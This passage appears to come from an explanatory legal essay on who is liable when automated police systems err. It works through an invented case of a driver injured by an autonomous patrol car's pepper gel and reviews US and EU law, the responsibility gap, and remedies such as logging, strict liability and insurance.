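| Massachusetts, H.5444 | Stopping, force | Bans armed robots, with narrow police exceptions, and all robotic restraint | Passed the House; does not seem to have become law |
| New York, S3133 and A399 | Stopping, force | Similar bans, with civil penalties | Introduced in 2025; do not seem to have passed |
| California, AB 2681 | Force | Ban on armed robots, with narrow police exceptions | Vetoed in 2024 |
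| California, SB 93 | Force | Ban on armed robots that exempted police | Failed in February 2026 |
| California, military equipment law | Pursuit, force | Elected officials must approve police drones and robots | In force |
| North Dakota | Force | Bans lethal weapons on police drones | Enacted in 2015 |
| Virginia, Minnesota, Illinois | Force | Ban weapons on police drones | Enacted in 2015, 2020 and 2023 |
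| Ohio | Detection | Requires a warrant for some drone searches | Enacted in 2026 |
| Washington | Decision | A face match alone is not probable cause; a trained person must review decisions | Enacted in 2020 |
| Maryland | Decision | A face match needs independent supporting evidence | Enacted in 2024 |
| Virginia, plate readers | Stopping | An officer must confirm an alert or have other grounds | Enacted in 2025 |
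| European Union, Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Decision | No solely automated decisions unless a law authorizes them with safeguards | In force |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 5 | Detection, decision | Restricts live face recognition and forbids adverse decisions based on it alone | Bans apply since February 2025 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 14 | Decision | Human oversight, and two people to verify some biometric matches | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
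| United Kingdom, Data (Use and Access) Act | Decision | Allows many automated decisions with safeguards; stricter for biometric data | Enacted in 2025 |
| California; England and Wales, arrest statutes | Custody | Only a person can make an arrest | In force |
| China, Administrative Penalties Law | Decision | Officials must review automated recordings before using them for penalties | Revised in 2021 |
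| United Arab Emirates, data protection law | Decision | Right to object to automated decisions, but not against government authorities | Enacted in 2021 |

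## Who answers when an automated chain makes an error

Laws on armed robots and automated decisions mostly set out in advance what police may do. An innocent person hurt by a machine usually has to sue afterward, and American law on suing the police assumes that an officer chose to act. An automated arrest can involve half a dozen people and companies, none of whom chose to hurt anyone.

### An invented case

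The following case is invented, and no police force seems to run such a system. A roadside camera in an American city photographs the car of a man named Ortiz, and the software misreads an 8 on his plate as a B. The result matches the plate of a stolen car. A police drone takes off by itself and follows Ortiz into a parking lot, where a driverless patrol car blocks the exit. A recorded voice orders him to raise his hands. Ortiz is hard of hearing and reaches for his hearing aid, and the patrol car's software classifies the movement as a threat. A remote operator has three seconds to stop the car from using pepper gel, but she is watching another drone and does nothing. The car sprays the gel through his open window and permanently damages his left eye.

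| Possible defendant | Part in the injury |
| --- | --- |
| Remote operator | Did not cancel the spray |
| Police supervisor | Set the patrol car to spray unless somebody cancels |
| Police department | Dropped the manual check of plate alerts to save time |
| City | Bought the system and approved its use |
| Software vendor | Supplied the programs that misread the plate and saw a threat |
| Vehicle maker | Built the patrol car and fitted the nozzle |
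| Private drone contractor | Employed the operator and gave her four drones to watch |

### Suing the operator and the supervisor

People who sue the police for violating their constitutional rights usually rely on Section 1983, an 1871 federal statute. It applies to any person who uses state authority to deprive someone of those rights or causes this to happen. Ortiz would claim a violation of his right against unreasonable seizure. Software is not a person, so he has to find a human being or a city whose own conduct caused the violation.

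The seizure is easy to prove. Under *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), a roadblock case, the patrol car seized Ortiz when it blocked him, even though he was the wrong man. It would also have seized any passenger. *CA9*, a post on a Fourth Amendment blog, reports a ruling that officers who fired at a car to stop it had seized a passenger, whether or not they knew he was inside.

If the patrol car had hit Ortiz by accident, he would probably have no constitutional claim. In *Joshua Dimmig v. County of Pima* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected such a claim because the officers had caused an accident only through negligence.

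Ortiz must also show that the seizure was unreasonable, and a mistake can be reasonable. In *Hill v. California* (1971), police had good grounds to arrest a man named Hill but mistakenly arrested another man they found in his apartment. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest because the mistake was reasonable. The department could argue that a misread plate is the same kind of mistake, but anyone who looked at the photograph would have seen the 8. The spraying is even harder to defend, since Ortiz was sitting in a blocked car and threatening nobody.

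To get compensation for his eye, he would probably have to prove that the spraying was unreasonable, not just the stop. In *Brower*, the Supreme Court considered a driver who has time to stop at a roadblock but carelessly drives into it. It said that if the police's only fault was having no grounds for the stop, they would be responsible for his loss of freedom but not for his death.

The operator's best defense is that she did nothing. Federal appeals courts hold officers liable if they watch a colleague use excessive force and have a realistic chance to step in, but three seconds is hardly a realistic chance for someone watching another drone, and here a machine used the force, not a colleague. If the patrol car had needed her approval and she had given it, she would have used force herself, and the claim against her would be much stronger. Section 1983 therefore gives departments an unfortunate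 incentive to move people from in the loop to on the loop, where they are harder to sue.

The supervisor turned on automatic spraying weeks earlier, when he had never heard of Ortiz. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), he is not liable merely because he was in charge. Ortiz would need evidence of the supervisor's own misconduct, for example that he knew how often the cameras misread plates when he turned the spraying on.

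### Qualified immunity

Even if Ortiz proves a violation, both of them may have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The Supreme Court, for example, held that police had seized Roxanne Torres by shooting her, but left open whether the officers had immunity.

Courts often look for an earlier case with very similar facts. In *Rivas-Villegas v. Cortesluna* (2021), Officer Rivas-Villegas pressed his knee into Cortesluna's back for up to eight seconds while another officer handcuffed him. A court had already ruled against an officer who did much the same. The Supreme Court granted Rivas-Villegas immunity because the man in the earlier case was unarmed and the police were there about a noise complaint, whereas Cortesluna had a knife in his pocket and the police were responding to reported domestic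 violence.

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *The Supreme Court's License to Kill* (2021) argued that qualified immunity is especially dangerous with new police technology, because everything about the technology is unprecedented. The problem is real, but the group, which campaigns against police surveillance, overstates it. Several appeals courts have held that police may not pepper-spray someone who is neither resisting nor dangerous, and a judge could apply that rule whether an officer or a machine releases the spray. But the supervisor could argue that no earlier case had settled whether he could let a machine make the decision.

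Sankar (2018), in *What Happens When Police Robots Violate the Constitution?*, proposes making it easier for people to overcome qualified immunity when a robot uses excessive force, except in emergencies. Easing that burden makes sense because qualified immunity depends on precedent, so it protects police most when they use the newest machines. The exception needs tight limits, since a department could describe almost any stop of a stolen car as an emergency. Even with those limits, the proposal helps Ortiz only if he can identify a person who violated his rights.

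*Graham v. Connor* also makes courts lenient toward officers who must make split-second decisions. *Remote Killing and Fourth Amendment* proposes a stricter "Dallas test" for deadly force when an officer has time to think and less-lethal ways to seize the person are available. The test would not cover pepper gel, but its reasoning fits Ortiz's case well because the department had months to decide when the machine should spray, even though the machine had only three seconds.

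Reid suggests treating police robots like human officers in civil rights claims. A court could then ask whether a self-driving patrol car used excessive force without first finding a person at fault. But a robot has no money, so the claim would be worthless unless its owner had to pay, and the Supreme Court has refused to make cities pay for their human officers' actions simply because they employ them.

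### When the city has to pay

In many states the police department is legally part of the city, so Ortiz would have to sue the city. In *Monell v. New York City Dept. of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that people can sue a city when its own policy or custom violates their rights, but not merely because it employs someone who violates them. The policy in that case forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it.

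It is hard to hold a city liable when a human officer makes a mistake. In *Oklahoma City v. Tuttle* (1985), an officer shot a man dead outside a bar. The Supreme Court held that the wrongful actions of one employee who does not make policy are not enough to make the city liable.

An automated system may be different because its settings resemble a policy. An officer who sprays the wrong man may have misjudged him, but a patrol car that sprays people for reaching toward their ear is following a rule that somebody at the department approved, and it will do the same to the next person. If the police chief approved that rule, Ortiz's claim against the city may be stronger than his claim against any individual. Cities also can't claim qualified immunity.

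The city would answer that its policy was to spray dangerous people and that the software applied the policy wrongly. Ortiz would then have to show that the city ignored a known or obvious risk. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the Supreme Court gave the example of a city that arms its officers without training them in the limits on deadly force. Arming a patrol car without checking its plate alerts is arguably similar. A city with Roseville's record of misreads would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

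It is harder to determine who made the policy. UMKC School of Law's *Inside the Supreme Court* notes that the justices in *Monell* admitted they had only sketched the rules and left open what counts as official policy. Suppose the vendor releases an overnight update that makes the software quicker to flag threats, and nobody at the city reads the notice. The company has then changed when the police use force, and it is unclear whether the city has adopted any policy.

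Section 1983 does not cover federal officers. If the patrol car belonged to a federal agency, Ortiz would have to rely on a separate kind of constitutional claim that the Supreme Court has almost closed off.

### An unlawful arrest with nobody to blame

Errors in records separate the mistake from the arrest even further. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama investigator arrested Bennie Herring because a neighboring county's computer listed an active warrant for him. A court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. A clerk discovered this within 10 to 15 minutes, when she couldn't find the paper copy, but by then the police had searched Herring and his truck and found methamphetamine and a pistol.

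Both sides agreed that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court still voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence, because the mistake was isolated carelessness by someone who took no part in the arrest. The Court wrote that the arresting officers "did nothing improper."

Herring sought to exclude evidence from his trial, not to win damages, so the case does not decide whether Ortiz could win them. But it shows how an arrest can be unlawful even when the arresting officers behaved properly. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg warned that the ruling would do the most harm to innocent people arrested because of careless database errors. She also thought that lawsuits fail to remedy most Fourth Amendment violations. Excluding evidence would not help Ortiz, because there was no evidence to find.

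The majority left room for a stricter approach when police are reckless in maintaining a warrant system. A department that knows its records are full of errors and connects them to a machine that uses force would be a good candidate for that approach.

### Claims against the companies

Ortiz would argue that the operator, though employed by a private contractor, acted under state authority because she was doing police work. The operator might also have less protection than a police officer would. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison, partly because competition gives a private company reasons to do the job well. A later ruling granted immunity to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation, so the outcome is uncertain. Staff who fly drones in schools might not be liable under Section 1983 at all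 if a court treats them as private people defending others.

State law also allows claims that don't depend on the Constitution. Ortiz could sue the city for negligence, but states commonly limit what their cities have to pay. Florida's limit in 2025 was $200,000 per person unless the legislature approved more. These limits don't protect the vendor or the vehicle maker. He could sue both under product liability law, which recognizes three kinds of defect.

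- A **manufacturing defect** means that one unit differs from its design, for example because a faulty valve sprays the gel too hard.
- A **design defect** means that every unit is unreasonably dangerous although a safer design was practical. Software that compares the make and color of the car as well as the plate might be such a design.
- A **failure to warn** means that the maker did not tell buyers about a danger, such as a high rate of misreads at night.

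Ortiz's best argument is about the system's design, but American courts have not settled whether software is a "product." In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, which suggests that some courts will extend the law to software. The vendor could also cite a warning in the manual that police must confirm every alert. Such a warning is sensible, but it shifts the blame to the operator without giving her more time to check.

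The vehicle maker can say that its car worked perfectly, since it drove where the software sent it and the nozzle hit its target. Makers of components that aren't defective usually aren't liable for a dangerous system that someone else built from them. If the city itself connected the cameras, the drone and the patrol car, it created the most dangerous part of the system. But a city that sells nothing is not a manufacturer, so product liability law would not normally apply to it.

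Companies that sell to the federal government have an extra defense. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The rule protects federal decisions, so a company that sells patrol cars to a city probably can't use it. Some states may have other protections for suppliers who follow a government's design.

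A contract between the city and the vendor can also change who pays. The city may have agreed to indemnify the vendor, which means covering any damages a court orders the vendor to pay. Or the vendor may have capped what it owes the city at a year's fees. These terms don't bind Ortiz, who never signed them, but they affect how careful each side is. A vendor that knows taxpayers will cover its losses has less reason to fix the software.

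### The European Union's new product rules

The EU has dealt with software more directly. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the developer liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the rules into national law, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

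If Ortiz lived in France, the directive would help him most with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that its later updates introduce, so the vendor would probably have to answer for an overnight change to the threat software.

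The directive covers injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, but not the loss of liberty in itself. Ortiz would receive compensation for his eye under it, but an innocent driver whom the patrol car held for an hour without injury would have to rely on another law. The directive also applies only to those who make and supply products, not to police who use them badly.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have covered users of AI too. Claimants would still have had to prove that a user was at fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against European police therefore still depend mainly on each country's law.

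### When an error could be a crime

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, which is even harder to find in an automated chain. The federal crime of violating someone's civil rights requires a willful act, so it would not cover anyone who simply let the machine operate.

An interviewee told A&E that the person operating a robot by remote control "would clearly be responsible" for a wrongful death, just as someone who fires a gun is. That seems right for an operator who steers a robot onto someone, but it does not fit Ortiz's operator, who did not press anything. A three-second lapse while doing another part of her job would hardly amount to criminal negligence.

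The supervisor is a more plausible defendant. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. If he turned on automatic spraying after reading reports of frequent misreads and false threats, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless. A company could also commit a crime by faking its test results, and anyone who altered the records afterwards could face charges.

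Prosecutors may still prefer to charge the person closest to the machine. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. They also criticized how Uber supervised its test drivers. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

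### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody who deserves the blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behavior. The maker and operator of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap," in which nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

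Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it unfair to blame programmers who had warned of a weapon's limits, or a commander who could not control which targets it chose, and he thought punishing a machine made no sense. He also believed that war is tolerable only if someone can answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

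The usual answer is that the people who chose to deploy the machine remain responsible. They may not know what it will do to a particular person, but they know they can't predict it and send it out anyway. Sinclair quotes a military lawyer who says that those who decide to use fully autonomous robots should stay accountable to innocent victims, however good the programming was. The law has long held keepers of wild animals responsible in the same way. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbor, the owner must pay even if the cage was well built.

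This reply is convincing about compensation but less so about guilt. The tiger's owner has to pay but may not have done anything wicked, and a police chief who tested a machine carefully might be in the same position. Ortiz's case hardly depends on this difference, because almost everything in it was predictable. Cameras were known to misread plates, the department dropped the check that catches misreads, and the contractor gave the operator too much to watch. Responsibility is hard to assign because each of them contributed a little and can blame the others.

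### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility for an error, the person nearest to the machine may receive most of the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person a "moral crumple zone." Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who lost control of their plane in 2009 after its autopilot switched off.

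Ortiz's operator fits the description well. The records would show that she had three seconds and did nothing, and "operator error" would be a convenient finding for everyone else listed in the table. Vasquez's case is less clear because watching the road was her whole job.

Courts sometimes blame others as well as the person closest to the error. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot had looked down for his dropped phone. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. A jury can divide responsibility this way only if someone sues the company and can show how the design contributed, which is expensive.

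### Possible remedies

Keeping reliable records is the easiest improvement to make. The Policing Project's *Accountability* recommends independent safety testing and routine audits by an outside official, such as a state attorney general, in addition to automatically recording operators' commands. To make tampering detectable, each log entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry would invalidate every later code. The police would also have to send copies to someone outside the department, because otherwise they could rewrite the whole log.

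In October 2023 a self-driving Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators and later admitted to filing a false report, which shows why the copies matter. But good logs may also strengthen the moral crumple zone, because they would record precisely how the operator failed to act in the three seconds she had, but not the meeting months earlier at which the department set that limit.

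An independent investigation can examine that meeting. In the Uber case, federal investigators examined the company's safety culture as well as the driver's phone. A police department investigating its own patrol car might be less keen to examine its own safety culture. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame. People may speak more openly to these inspectors, but the inspectors' findings don't compensate anyone. A country would also need enough experts to run such investigations, and Joh has proposed a federal robotics commission that could develop this expertise in the United States.

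A city could also name one senior officer who must approve the system's settings and every update, and who can switch the system off. In Ortiz's case, this would rule out the excuse that nobody had read the vendor's notice and make the city's policy easier to prove. The officer needs time and technical help to understand what he or she is approving. Otherwise the officer becomes another crumple zone, taking the blame for a system he or she doesn't understand. The Policing Project also proposes letting vendors disable robots that police use unlawfully, though vendors might hesitate to do this to a paying customer.

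None of these measures compensates Ortiz for the eye injury. Strict liability would do so most directly, because the police agency would pay whether or not anyone was careless. Sinclair proposes this for fully autonomous police machines that wrongly cause death or serious injury. The injured person could sue the agency without working out which part of the automated chain had failed, and the agency could bring the manufacturer into the lawsuit to recover some of the money.

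Strict liability could also make departments more careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department makes 10,000 automated stops a year, and 1% of them target the wrong person, each causing an average of $20,000 in harm. The total harm is $2 million a year. A manual check costs $30 per stop, or $300,000 a year, and prevents 90% of the mistakes.

- If only one victim in ten can win compensation, the check saves the department $180,000, so skipping it is cheaper.
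- If every victim receives compensation, the check saves $1.8 million and is well worth the cost.

Sinclair's rule is narrower than the one in this example. It would not cover someone held by a machine for an hour without injury, or perhaps someone whose eyes recovered from the gel. It also applies only to fully autonomous machines, so the city could argue that Ortiz's operator, with her three seconds, was supervising this one. A better rule would cover any force that a machine uses without a person's specific approval. Sinclair also expects strict liability to discourage small departments from buying such machines, which he considers an advantage. The Policing Project's *Force* would go further and prohibit police from using robots to apply force to people, so the patrol car could not have carried the gel.

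Insurance would ensure that there is money for compensation. If a state required police to insure their machines, an insurer could demand a plate check before covering a patrol car, and could charge more after each mistake. Insurers already have some influence over American police. In 2010 the small city of Maywood, California, disbanded its police department after losing its liability coverage. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for machines like this one. Large cities also often insure themselves. In those cities, no outside company would check the patrol cars, and taxpayers would pay the compensation for Ortiz's eye.
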